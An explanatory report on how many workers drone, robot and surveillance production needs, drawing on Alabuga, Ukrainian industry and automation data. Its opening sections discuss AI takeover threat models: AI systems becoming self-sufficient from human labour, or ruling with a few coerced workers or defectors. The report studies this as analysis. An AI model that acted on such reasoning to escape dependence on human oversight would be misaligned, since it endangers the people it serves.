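# Could drones, robots and surveillance systems be built and run without a large human workforce?

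## What would it mean to build these systems without a large workforce?

Drones, robots and surveillance networks are called automated because they do work that people used to do, such as flying over a field, moving a crate or watching a street, with little or no human control at the moment of use. But even the most autonomous of them depend on a large human workforce. People mine the copper and lithium, wind the motors, solder the circuit boards, test and repair the finished products and, quite often, sit at a screen while they run. How big that workforce is, and how far machines could replace it, are questions of industrial staffing, though people mostly raise them for political reasons.

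An AI system that could plan a campaign as well as any general staff and steer ten thousand drones at once would still need people or machines to mine the metals, assemble the drones, replace cracked propellers and guard the warehouse. The AI industry already has this problem with its data centres. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an electricians' union that wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade to wire them.

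One reason to ask is the fear of an AI takeover, in which AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's seize control and, in the most extreme version, kill everyone. AI Impacts, a research group, published the argument that killing all humans would be suicide for an AI that depends on our economy. People run the power plants and make the spare parts. The chips that AI models run on last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is in the heads of engineers at a few firms. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the point at which this dependence would end, when a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow without humans. Until then, the dependence is a reason for AI systems not to kill everyone, but Cotra notes that they could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did key physical tasks for them.

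The other fear is of human rulers. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. A state with automated industry would need them for neither, Binder argues, so a small group in command of the machines could ignore everyone else.

How small the workforce must be depends on the scenario. An AI that wiped out humanity and meant to keep operating afterward would need systems that run without any human workers. A dictator, or an AI content to rule people, could rely on more than a handful of workers, provided there were few enough to pay, watch or frighten.

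### No people, a few thousand, or many without skills

Read strictly, "without a large workforce" means without any people. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems and the physical industry that sustains them, able to keep copying themselves if every human died. Just to avoid powering down, Cotra writes, the AIs would have to operate robots that maintain the power supply and the buildings around the chips. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Software capable of running repair robots would not meet the definition by itself, because if human crews still maintained the power stations when everyone died, there might be too few robots to take over.

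Running for a while would not meet the standard either, because the system would eventually fail without replacement parts. A data centre might run unattended for some time, and an AI could make its stock of chips last longer by using fewer of them. This may be one of the obvious partial remedies that a reader said the AI Impacts post overlooked, but it only postpones the failure.

But the industry would not have to run well. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages in the automation of any sector. At "adequacy", machines would produce something without people, even if removing the people destroyed most of the output. At "parity", removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left. Farming has tractors and combine harvesters but has not reached adequacy, because the harvest would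 be zero if nobody worked in it. An industry can therefore need very few workers per tonne of output and still produce nothing without them. Bare self-sufficiency seems to require something close to adequacy in the production of AI hardware, which is far short of supremacy.

A weaker reading allows a few thousand people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robots and self-driving cars, disagree about both this version and the strict one. Cotra thinks the strict version is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. For the weaker version, Cotra imagines millions of robots with a little human work left over, like that of the person who picks things up and puts them down in an almost fully automated factory. Lee doubts that so little would remain. If a mine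 in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the job that its machines cannot do, that person has to be at the mine. People also have to be on site to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect fibre cables. Lee guesses that tens of millions of people would be needed, though he does not commit to that order of magnitude.

The number of people needed depends a good deal on where the leftover work is. A thousand hours of it a week in one industrial park comes to 25 full-time jobs. The same work spread over a thousand remote sites, at an hour each, might take several hundred people or a great deal of travel.

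Another option is to use a large workforce that doesn't need to be skilled. Under AI-directed labour, people do physical work by following step-by-step instructions from an AI, perhaps through an earpiece, while a head-mounted camera lets the AI see what they see. Lee expects this to be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes that people would refuse. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* puts AI-directed human labour first of three phases of industrial growth, before machines that reproduce themselves. Such a workforce could be enormous, but its members would be easy to replace because the AI would supply the expertise.

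The obstacle is tacit knowledge, the skill that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that either companies will have trained AI systems on that knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, or the systems will be good enough at learning to work it out by trial and error.

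How many people these systems need is a separate question from how skilled those people must be. Cotra's example in the interview, a thousand unskilled people, is the easiest case on both counts. The number matters to her because of what it implies for a takeover. AI systems that need a million people need something like a society, but if they need only a few hundred or a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. She guesses that tens of millions of people sustain the current AI population, and she would like somebody to map the whole chain and count them.

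### Buying parts, or being cut off from them

All of these numbers depend on whether the builder can buy parts. A workshop that orders its motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards on the world market may employ thirty people, but it relies on the labour of far more in mines, refineries and component factories on several continents. It doesn't have to hire or persuade any of them, because the price of the parts covers their wages. A builder cut off from that market by sanctions or war, or because everyone else is dead, has to supply all that labour itself or manage without the parts.

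*Direct labour* is the hours people spend assembling and testing the product. *Upstream labour* is the hours people spend making the parts, materials, tools and energy that go into it. The workshop pays wages only for direct labour, while the isolated builder needs people or machines for both.

Economists estimate upstream labour with input-output tables, a method that Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. As Binder explains it, statisticians ask every business what it buys and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. Aircraft makers buy aluminium, aluminium smelters buy electricity and ore, and one can follow the purchases back as far as the data go. With the number of workers in each industry, the chain of purchases becomes a chain of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* does this for the United States: each column gives the jobs that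 a million dollars of one industry's production generates, directly and indirectly, across all industries. (The Bureau withdrew the tables in February 2026 because of an error in the underlying data, and promised new ones with its next employment projections.)

The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* uses an earlier edition of the tables. It gives 289 supplier jobs for every 100 jobs in US durable manufacturing, which includes machinery, vehicles and electronics. The figure is 936 for motor vehicles, 180 for aerospace and 56 for computers. These counts include the people who replace worn-out machines and buildings, whom the Bureau's tables leave out.

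I would not lean​ on any single ratio.

The car figure is high partly because the statistics place most car parts in a separate industry. If car plants made their own seats, the ratio would fall but the amount of work would stay the same. The computer figure is probably low because many components come from abroad and the Bureau's employment tables cover only domestic jobs. Direct jobs also include managers and clerks, who don't assemble or test anything. Even so, the ratios give an idea of how many people an industry would need if it had no suppliers. On these figures, a car industry with 100 people of its own would need more than a thousand.

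The same source gives 1.8 direct jobs and 4.9 supplier jobs per million dollars of demand for durable goods. If a job means 2,000 hours a year, a thousand dollars' worth of these goods takes roughly 13 hours of work, about 10 of them at suppliers. This is an average for American industry, and a drone made elsewhere with cheaper labour could take many more hours per thousand dollars.

A small ruling group with something to export can keep buying what it needs for years. An AI in hiding could also buy from suppliers who didn't know who the customer was. That is much easier than winning over every engineer in the supply chain. If humans went extinct, there would be nobody to buy from. Most real cases fall between these extremes. A country under sanctions, for example, still has smugglers, stockpiles and a few friendly neighbours.

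### The headcount formula

A short sum turns all this work into a number of people:

people = [P × (a + u) + N × (m + r)] / H

- P is the number of units that the builder turns out in a year.
- a is the direct labour in each unit, in hours, and u is the upstream labour.
- N is the number of units in service.
- m is the hours of maintenance that each unit in service takes in a year.
- r is the hours of operation per unit per year: piloting, watching screens, changing batteries, and a share of the time spent guarding the site.
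- H is the number of hours that one person works in a year.

P × (a + u) is the year's building work, and N × (m + r) is the year's repair and operating work. Armies have long done similar calculations. RAND, a US research organisation, described the US Army's version in a 2007 briefing. To find how many maintenance staff a unit needs, planners multiply the yearly maintenance hours for one piece of equipment by the number of pieces, then divide by the hours one soldier has available for that work in a year. This is N × m / H in the notation above.

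H is smaller than a full-time schedule suggests. *Civil Service Employees*, a text from a US Army course, counts 1,736 productive hours in a 2,080-hour year (52 weeks of 40 hours). For soldiers in the field, the Army has to subtract time for sleep, laundry, guard duty and moving camp. According to RAND, the Army tried to measure that time in 1983, reportedly without finishing the data collection, and in 1992 it adjusted the old figures on expert advice. The uncertainty in H matters little, because choosing 1,736 or 2,080 changes a headcount by about a fifth, whereas r can range from almost nothing to thousands of hours.

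H matters most for round-the-clock duties. *Computation Of Security Force Requirements*, from the same course, measures guard posts and patrols in man-hours per year. A post staffed day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five people working 1,736 hours each. The same arithmetic applies to piloting drones or monitoring camera feeds around the clock.

Which kind of labour matters most depends on which tasks machines have already taken over, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a builder makes 10,000 machines a year and keeps 20,000 in service. Each new machine takes 5 direct hours and 15 upstream hours, and each one in use takes 10 hours of maintenance and 100 of operation a year. With H at 1,736, the total is about 1,380 people. Buying in all the parts removes u from the builder's own total, but this cuts it by fewer than 90 people because operation takes most of the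 hours. If software did nearly all the operating, so that r fell to 1, the total would drop to about 240, and buying in the parts would cut that by more than a third.

The split between building and operating labour also depends on how long the hardware lasts. In a steady state, the number of units in service (N) equals the number built per year (P) multiplied by their lifetime in years. A single-use drone spends almost no time in service, so nearly all of its labour goes into building it, whereas a camera that stays up for ten years takes most of its labour to operate, at least if somebody watches the footage.

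Putting a robot on the assembly line lowers a, but if people built the robot, mined its metals or repair it, a share of their hours belongs in u. The total saving may still be large, but it is then smaller than the fall in a. Self-sufficient AI requires a, u, m and r all to reach zero. AI-directed labour may not lower the total, and might raise it if beginners work more slowly than the experts they replace.

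The sum can understate the number of people needed in three ways. It pools hours as though one person could move instantly between jobs in Chile and Taiwan, so it gives only a minimum where the work is scattered, which is Lee's point about the mine. It leaves out designers and managers unless their hours are added to the other terms. It also spreads the labour of building factories and tools over the products they make, which works for steady production but gives too low a figure during a rapid expansion, when the factories have to be built first. The following sections fill in the terms, starting with *a*, the hours people spend assembling drones.

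## Who assembles drones today?

Russia and Ukraine both build drones in large numbers, and both have had to put people with no relevant experience on the assembly line. Ukraine made a few hundred drones in 2022 and about 2 million in 2024, and it expects to make about 7 million in 2026, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026). If output grew by the same percentage each year from 2024 to 2026, the 2025 total would be a little under 4 million. Ukraine's military intelligence service says Russia plans to build 60,000 long-range drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone*.

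The two totals cover very different machines. Ukraine's is in the millions, so it must consist mostly of small, cheap craft such as FPV drones, which a pilot flies through the drone's camera. Russia's long-range drones are small aircraft that can fly more than 2,000 kilometres with a warhead of up to 90 kilograms. Each takes far more work to build than an FPV drone, so Ukraine's larger total doesn't imply a larger workforce.

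### Alabuga

Russia's best-known drone plant is in the Alabuga special economic zone, an industrial park outside Yelabuga in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometres east of the Ukrainian border. It makes the Geran-2, a Russian version of Iran's single-use Shahed-136 attack drone. Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant* describes a plan in stages, in which Iran first shipped disassembled drones for the plant to put together. The plant would then make the airframes itself and fit them with Iranian components, and later source as many of those components as it could in Russia.

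Finding workers was harder. *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone* (Faragasso and Albright, 2024) draws on documents leaked from the plant. In early December 2022, a manager complained that the drone projects had hired only 16 of the 479 people they needed. A month later, almost three quarters of the posts were still vacant, especially those in leadership. The company raised pay and sought teenage workers.

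Some of them came from Alabuga Polytechnic, a college inside the zone that takes Russians aged 15 or 16 for four years of combined study and work. Faragasso and Albright estimate that about a third of its students worked on drones. In the spring of 2023, the company sent at least 100 students and 10 staff to Iran for two months to learn how to make the airframe. According to Ukrainska Pravda, students have classes in the morning and work on the production line in the afternoon from their first year. The college demands that students who leave repay it for tuition, uniforms and lodging. One expelled student told Radio Liberty that the bill was almost 100,000 roubles, around $1,400.

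The company also recruited young women abroad, mostly in Africa, through a programme called Alabuga Start. By mid-2024 workers had come from at least 27 countries. The programme offered jobs in hospitality, catering or "production", with good pay and a professional certificate, and required applicants to know only 100 words of Russian or English. Recruiters did not tell them that they might be building attack drones, yet Faragasso and Albright estimate that more than 90% of them worked in drone production. The women have their passports taken on arrival, according to an October 2026 report by Victor Cha of CSIS and Joseph Kim of the George W. Bush Institute, which The Insider's *Up to 12,000 North Koreans work under conditions of forced labor* (2026) summarises.

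The leaked documents also show how the plant planned to build aircraft with such a workforce. It divided its staff into small teams. A team in the design, production-planning or IT departments had one leading specialist, two senior specialists and four student interns. On the simplest airframe work, where the plant put the foreign recruits, one leading specialist and two senior specialists supervised eight trainees. The programme's advertising lists the tasks as gluing, cutting, drying, painting, assembling and checking. Faragasso and Albright note that inexperienced people can learn many of these tasks quickly on the job.

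So even the easiest work needed roughly one experienced person for every three beginners. Some of the supervisors had little experience themselves, since they were students just back from Iran or earlier recruits. The full plan for early 2023 put more than 1,100 people on the day shift, over 70% of them students or foreign recruits. Faragasso and Albright don't know whether the team structure outlasted the plant's first months. But a later job advertisement for composite workers with no experience or professional education also listed openings for two senior line operators.

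### Did the North Koreans arrive?

Students and foreign women could not staff the expansion that followed. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, estimated that Alabuga Start had no more than 1,000 overseas workers. In June 2025, the Japanese broadcaster NHK reported that North Korea was considering sending 25,000 workers to the region. That November, Ukrainian intelligence claimed that Russia planned to bring 12,000 North Koreans to Alabuga by the end of the year to work shifts of at least 12 hours for about $2.50 an hour.

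For some time there was only a claim of a plan to send North Korean workers. *Alabuga*, from the specialist North Korea publication 38 North, called 12,000 workers a more realistic number than 25,000 but described the deployment as unconfirmed. *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026), a study of satellite images that CSIS published in March, still described the nature and extent of any North Korean role in production as unknown.

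Stronger evidence came in September 2026 from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 countries including the United States, South Korea and Japan. The monitors estimate that up to 25,000 North Koreans work in Russia's drone industry, according to The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026). The Bulgarian article *С фалшиви студентски визи* quotes a passage from the monitors' report that places all 25,000 at Alabuga.

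"Up to 25,000" is best read as a ceiling, because it is hard to reconcile with the monitors' other figures. They also estimate that 15,000 to 30,000 North Koreans were working in all of Russia at the end of 2025. Unless many more arrived in 2026, 25,000 could be building drones only if the total was near the top of that range and few were doing other work. Press accounts of the same report also differ on what most of the workers do. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia using North Korean laborers on student visas to illicitly build drones* says the majority make drones, while the Bulgarian article says they work mainly in construction and farming.

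Visa records are consistent with a large inflow of North Korean workers. Censor.NET's *Russia has engaged up to 25,000 workers from North Korea* reports that Russia issued more than 36,400 visas to North Koreans in 2025, nearly four times as many as the year before, and that about 35,800 of them were student visas. Student visas hide workers from sanctions, but they don't show where the holders work. An earlier investigation by The Insider found North Koreans with such visas on building sites as well as in factories.

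Cha and Kim's October report repeats the figure of 12,000. They took it from Ukrainian intelligence, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026) makes clear, so their report is not a second confirmation. The most concrete evidence is a single court case. *Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility* (Sokolin, 2026) reported that a Yelabuga court had convicted a North Korean man of stealing and using a credit card, and that the case exposed his job at the drone plant. North Koreans did arrive, probably in the thousands, but nobody outside the governments involved seems to have a firm count.

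### Beds, workers and hours per drone

Analysts have estimated the workforce at Alabuga from its housing, because no headcount has been published. In July 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the housing under construction there would hold about 41,000 workers. It estimated that the prefabricated dormitories had up to 13,840 places, which 38 North notes would be enough for 12,000 labourers plus some technicians and guards. Bermudez and colleagues, using images up to early 2026, estimated about 20,000 places.

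The lower figure covers only the 67 finished housing units, whereas the Institute's appears to cover the whole expansion. But unfinished buildings don't explain all of the difference. The CSIS study identifies up to 93 residential buildings, built or planned, near the drone factory, and at the same density those would hold only about 28,000 people. The two teams probably counted different buildings or made different guesses about how many people share a room.

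Neither figure is a count of drone workers. Some beds may be empty or used by construction crews or employees of the zone's other companies, and workers from the surrounding towns don't need one. Bermudez and colleagues conclude only that some of the new residents are likely to work on drones. Ukrainska Pravda reports that Alabuga created 25,000 jobs in 2025 and guesses that total employment is in the tens of thousands. Cha and Kim again cite Ukrainian intelligence, which believes the plan is to expand the drone plant's workforce from about 1,000 people to 40,000.

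The plant reportedly makes more than 5,500 drones a month. Dividing that by any of these staff numbers would not give output per worker, because none is a count of the people who built those drones.

The 2023 plans are a better basis for estimating labor per drone because they give staff and output for the same plant and period. They called for 1,100 people on the day shift and about 5,300 drones with airframes made at Alabuga by August 2025. Over the two and a half years from the training trip to Iran, that averages nearly 180 drones a month, or about six months of one person's work per drone. At 1,736 productive hours a year, the US Army's figure from the first section, each drone would take about 900 hours. The 12-hour shifts would raise that figure.

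This is a rough estimate based on a plan, and it covers more than direct labour, the *a* in the headcount formula. The 1,100 people include designers, managers and support staff, as well as workers who make airframes, which counts as upstream labour because an airframe is a part. The plant also would not have needed its full staff from the first day. A night shift would raise the estimate, but assembling and testing a Geran still probably takes well below 900 hours of labour. The plans don't show how far below.

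At the planned output per worker, making 5,500 drones a month would take some 34,000 people, close to the reported target of 40,000. The match may be a coincidence, since the plant has had three years to get faster but has probably also taken on work that Iran used to do. Bermudez and colleagues think the newer buildings around it make components such as engines and guidance systems. If the match isn't a coincidence, Russia raised its output about thirtyfold over the 2023 plan mostly by adding people.

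Ukraine's drones must each take far less than 900 hours of labour, because building 7 million at that rate would occupy more than 3.6 million full-time workers. At this volume, each hour of direct labour per drone requires about 4,000 people. If an average Ukrainian drone took five hours to assemble and test (an assumed figure), the country would need about 20,000 assemblers, and cutting one hour would free a fifth of them.

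### The labour shortage in Ukraine

Many competing firms, often startups, make Ukraine's drones, and they are short of workers. *Shortage of engineers becomes a bottleneck for Ukraine’s defence tech*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes an April 2026 survey of 27 defence technology companies by CORE Team, a recruitment agency. Together, the companies had hired thousands of people and grown their workforce by more than half in a year. All of them expected to grow further and complained of a lack of qualified candidates, and almost nine in ten had raised salaries. A recruitment agency has an interest in describing labour as scarce, and 27 firms are a small part of an industry with thousands, but other evidence also suggests a shortage.

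In July, defence technology vacancies on DOU.ua, a popular Ukrainian board for technology jobs, drew an average of 1.5 to 3.8 applications each, while civilian software jobs drew dozens. Because of the board's focus, these figures are better evidence about engineers than about assemblers. One company hired away a production manager by offering three times the salary and free housing. Others are begging retired specialists to come back, and some people with rare skills work for several manufacturers at once.

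Assembly jobs are easier to fill. Vyriy Drone, a Ukrainian manufacturer, runs an academy for people with no relevant experience, and its head of human resources told Bloomberg that assembly workers can be trained in weeks. When a deadline is close, some firms send accountants and personnel staff to help assemble drones. This is a sign of a worker shortage, but it also shows that some of the work takes little training. The chief operating officer of another firm, BlueBird Tech, worked in marketing until 2024, when he joined to assemble drones in something like a garage. Within two years, he was running production at a factory.

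Workers who can design drones and organise production lines are scarce. Recruiters say there are so few hardware developers, radio-frequency and antenna specialists, and chemists of certain kinds that the recruiters know practically every candidate. Sergii Vysotskyi, of the National Association of Ukrainian Defence Industries, says production managers and process engineers, who turn a working design into steps that others can follow, are also scarce. He says a company may find enough welders and assemblers but still have no one to oversee or expand the lines.

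A shortage of engineers can stop a firm from changing its product, while a shortage of assemblers reduces its output. Troops at the front may need a new design within weeks, and BlueBird Tech cannot answer some of their requests because it has too few engineers. Alabuga had less of this problem at first because it was copying a finished design and Iranians trained its first workers, though leadership posts were still among the hardest to fill. A headcount that omits designers and managers can therefore make an industry look easier to staff than it is.

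Replacing assemblers with machines would remove most of the people from the factory floor, but Ukrainian firms would still need the workers they find hardest to hire. Machinery set up for one design might even require more process engineers each time the design changed. Software that could do the work of a radio engineer or a production planner would ease the shortage more than an assembly robot would, though it would remove fewer jobs.

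Some of the labour shortage is specific to a country at war. Ukraine's working-age population had been shrinking for decades before millions fled abroad and others joined the army. Russia attacks the factories with missiles and drones, which deters applicants. But the war also helps defence companies recruit, because men of military age who work for them are exempt from the draft, a benefit that no peacetime employer can offer. Output is also limited by scarce capital and by landlords who refuse to rent out buildings that might become targets, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by Meduza. Partly for these reasons, Ukrainian companies are setting up production in Britain, Germany, Estonia and the United States.

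Training more specialists will be slow. All 32 of the first graduates of a master's programme in uncrewed aircraft at the Kyiv School of Economics went straight into the industry. Only 671 students in Ukraine began a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering in 2025, and they will need years to finish it.

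## How far can drone and robot factories run without people?

Automating the assembly of a small drone can save only a few hours of work per drone. 33live, a news site in Russia's Vladimir region, reported on a volunteer who takes about three hours to build a quadcopter from several hundred small parts. AERO-HIT, a company in Russia's Far East, claims 249 jobs and an output of up to 10,000 FPV drones a month, according to ITnews' *РФ "розганяє" конвеєр FPV*. At 1,736 hours a year per person, that is about 3.6 hours per drone. The two figures agree partly by luck, because the second is based on a claimed staff and a claimed maximum output. Still, both suggest that *a*, the direct labour in an FPV drone, is nearer three hours than thirty.

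Assembling Ukraine's 7 million drones a year would take about 12,000 workers at three hours per drone. Full automation could replace at most those 12,000 workers, a modest number for a country with hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Long-range drones and humanoid robots probably take far more hours each, but their makers must spread the cost of the machinery over fewer units.

### From the parts shelf to the box

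Bringing parts to the line is one of the easier jobs to automate. www1.ru's *"Kalashnikov" for the first time presented a flexible robotic factory* (2026) describes a cell that the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov and two partners demonstrated in May 2026. A mobile robot carried metal blanks from a store to a lathe, and a collaborative robot, an arm designed to work safely beside people, then loaded them. Such automation works well when parts arrive in trays or on pallets, facing a known direction. If they arrive loose in a bag, someone usually has to sort them first or set up a machine to do it.

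Circuit boards are the most automated part of the product. Machines pick components off reels, place them on the board and solder them, while a person mainly loads reels and clears jams. Checking the boards is largely automatic too. In June 2026, Moscow Polytechnic University set up a small production section for drone electronics, with cameras that inspect each board and equipment that tests its circuits. But CNews, a Russian technology site, reports that the university will also train operators, process engineers and quality engineers there.

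The handwork a frame needs depends on its size and material. A computer-controlled cutter can make the flat carbon-fibre plates of a small quadcopter with little help. Larger airframes involve the gluing, trimming and painting that Alabuga gave to its recruits. Machines can do some of this work too. Researchers at the China Academy of Space Technology built a robot that drills holes in military drone fuselages twice as fast as skilled technicians and without rejects, according to DroneXL, which cites a *South China Morning Post* article on their study. Drilling suits a robot because the fuselage stays still and the holes are in the same places every time.

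Cables are much harder for robots to handle. A cable bends when a gripper grips it, so its end is rarely where the robot is programmed to find it, and the connector may have to go into a socket deep inside the frame. Temerland, a Ukrainian company, published a video of workers building its Gnom ground drones by hand. Focus's *16 "Гномов" для ВСУ* reported that a tablet in the workshop listed about 24 operations, and another tablet showed that the workers were fitting the wiring harnesses. Temerland has automated the supervision with software that gives workers instructions and video tips for each stage, but people still handle the parts. The company plans to make 1,000 of the machines in a year this way.

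Final assembly also involves tightening many screws. A humanoid robot has more than 2,000 of them, in various sizes, according to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, an article on a new plant in Liuzhou, China, where robot arms help workers tighten them. If each took ten seconds, tightening them all would take more than five hours per robot, though suppliers presumably drive some of them before the parts arrive.

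Calibration follows assembly and gives a machine's software the exact direction of its cameras and the size of its sensors' errors. *China's smaller manufacturers look to catch the automation wave* (Teng, 2025) describes a factory owned by the Chinese company Neolix, where a robotic arm moves a half-built delivery vehicle while workers calibrate the vehicle's cameras. The factory's manager says many decisions there still need human judgement and skill. Routine calibration can be automatic, with the camera looking at a known pattern, but a unit that won't calibrate needs a diagnosis.

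The same is true of testing. A test can run unattended for hours, and most of the labour goes into finding out why a unit failed. DroneXL recalls a video of the Mavic 2 production line at DJI, the Chinese drone maker, in which drones moved between stations by themselves and completed various tests. Packing and storage are even easier to automate, because a boxed product is among the most predictable objects in a factory.

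### One robot every ten minutes

UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, began production at its Liuzhou plant on 12 September 2026. The company describes the plant as a factory where robots build robots. It covers 14,000 square metres and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026).

UBTech's own humanoid robots mostly unload, stack and carry materials. The Free Press Journal lists the equipment for final assembly as collaborative arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. These manipulators take the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it, a sign that people still do some of the work by hand. TechRadar's *China's UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot* reports that the robots in final assembly work alongside human operators. UBTech said in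 January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoid was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

The figure most headlines repeated, one robot every ten minutes, is the interval between finished units. Several machines can be at different stages of assembly at once, as the Latvian site Mixnews explains, so the interval doesn't show how long each one spends in the factory. Each robot spends more than four hours in testing alone, so at that rate at least 24 would be under test at any moment. The Russian broadcaster Channel Five was therefore wrong to report that making a robot takes no more than ten minutes.

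It doesn't give the labour per robot either, which is the interval multiplied by the number of people working on the line. At a ten-minute interval, each robot would take 10 hours of labour with 60 people on a shift and 50 hours with 300. Mixnews notes that UBTech has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

At one robot every ten minutes, the line needs about 1,670 hours to make its annual capacity of 10,000, or roughly one eight-hour shift a day for a working year. Running day and night, it could in principle make more than 50,000 a year. Another Chinese factory finishes a humanoid every 30 minutes and also reaches about 10,000 a year, according to Fox News. That takes 5,000 hours, or about three shifts a day. China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026) reports that Leju Robotics' pilot line in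 Shenzhen assembles a smaller research robot in two hours and can make 500 to 1,000 a year. Making 1,000 at two hours each would fill one shift a day for a year, which suggests that the line finishes one robot before the next is far along.

UBTech also hasn't shown that its new Liuzhou line can sustain this pace. The line would need only about 150 hours to build the 921 full-size robots the company sold in the first half of 2026. Most of the 16,123 humanoids it sold in that period were smaller models.

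### Factories with the lights off

Some factories, called lights-out factories, run for long periods with nobody on the floor. Teng reports that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, has one where robotic arms and sensors can make smartphones without people. Phones suit this kind of factory because a company can sell millions of one design and because much of a phone is circuit board.

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, is the usual older example. In 2003 the American magazine *Business 2.0* reported that FANUC's robots were building about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days. After that, someone would presumably have had to restock or repair them, so the figure measures how long people could stay away, not how many people the plant needed. FANUC employs thousands of people, but many of them design, sell or service its products elsewhere.

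The term is also now used loosely. Russia's industry minister has told state corporations to plan "dark" workshops, and he says that Rostec, the state arms and technology group, already has at least two. Rostec's head, Sergei Chemezov, cited a workshop at the truck maker KamAZ as an example of robotisation. According to 360.ru, a Russian news site, he said that only operators work there and robots do everything else, so the workshop may be highly automated, but it is not empty. The head of Promobot, a Russian robot maker, told the business daily Kommersant that people are needed at the start to fit a robot into the process and prepare tooling for each part, and that the robots need maintenance afterwards. He says an operator no longer has to stand there all the time.

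Ushkuynik, a Russian drone developer, makes the boldest claim about automated drone production. Its head, Alexei Chadayev, told a weapons publication in September 2026 that a robotic line inside a shipping container can assemble up to 400 "Zhivoder" strike drones a day, according to the Russian newspaper Yuzhny Federalny. The company had adapted the drone's design for automated production, and he said the drone was already in serial production. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, reported the next day that Ushkuynik was showing its automatic assembly system for the first time, at a technology congress in Moscow.

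If the line ran every day at its maximum rate, it would make 146,000 drones a year and replace about 250 assemblers who each take three hours per drone. That is plausible for a design meant for robots, but a maximum rate announced at an exhibition is weak evidence of regular output. Chadayev himself had complained to Volga News three months earlier that Russian products do well at exhibitions and on test ranges but mass production is missing. The claim also leaves out who makes the parts, loads them into the container and clears jams.

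XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, has started mass production of a humanoid robot called IRON. Channel Five reports the developers' claim that it will be among the first humanoids to walk off the production line by themselves. This would show that the robot can walk, but not that it was built without people, since a robot assembled entirely by hand could do the same.

### The cost of freezing a design

Some manufacturers could automate more but choose not to. Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian company whose products are used by more than 60 military units, makes up to 20 small design changes a month and a major upgrade every six months. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, its chief business development officer, Mykyta Rozhkov, told Business Insider that a drawback of automation is having to freeze a version of the product. A line set up for thousands of identical drones may have to stop for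 a long and expensive refit when a circuit board changes or the drone needs a new radio frequency. Workers assembling drones by hand can start on the new version as soon as someone shows them what changed.

Freezing a design is especially risky in the war in Ukraine. Members of Ukraine's Territorial Defence Forces say that a weapon can become useless within four to eight weeks as the enemy adapts. Large machines are also hard to replace after a missile strike, whereas a company with several small workshops can lose one and keep working.

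Whether automation pays depends on how many units a factory makes before the design changes. A manufacturer should automate a task if

hours saved per unit × hourly wage × units made before the next redesign > cost of retooling

Suppose a machine saves two hours of labour per drone and labour costs $6 an hour (both numbers are invented). The machine then saves $12 per drone. The table shows the total saving before each redesign.

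| Drones a month | Redesigns | Drones per version | Wages saved per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 a month | 50 | $600 |
| 10,000 | 20 a month | 500 | $6,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 every six months | 60,000 | $720,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 every six months | 600,000 | $7.2 million |

If retooling costs $100,000, the machine has to make more than 8,300 drones of each version to recover that cost, so only the last two manufacturers should automate. The second and third have the same output and machine and differ only in how often they change the product. The small manufacturer should stay with handwork unless a change costs less than $600, which might not pay for two days of an engineer's time.

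The savings also have to cover the cost of the machinery. One Russian entrepreneur told Kommersant that setting up this kind of automated production costs tens of millions of dollars. If automation saves $12 per drone, a $20 million plant would have to make about 1.7 million drones to recover its cost, close to a quarter of what all of Ukraine expects to build in 2026. A plant in a richer country would recover its cost sooner, because each hour of labor saved is worth more.

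Retooling also means lost output. If the line stops for a week, an army at war may care much more about the missing drones than about the wages saved by automation.

A ruler who wanted as few workers as possible would use the same rule but count hours instead of dollars. In the second row, the machine saves 1,000 hours of assembly per version. Retooling reduces the workforce if it takes fewer than 1,000 hours of other people's work, even if those people are expensive and the factory loses money. So a builder who fears workers would automate earlier than one who only wants profit. But that builder would swap assemblers for process engineers, who would be harder to replace if they refused to work.

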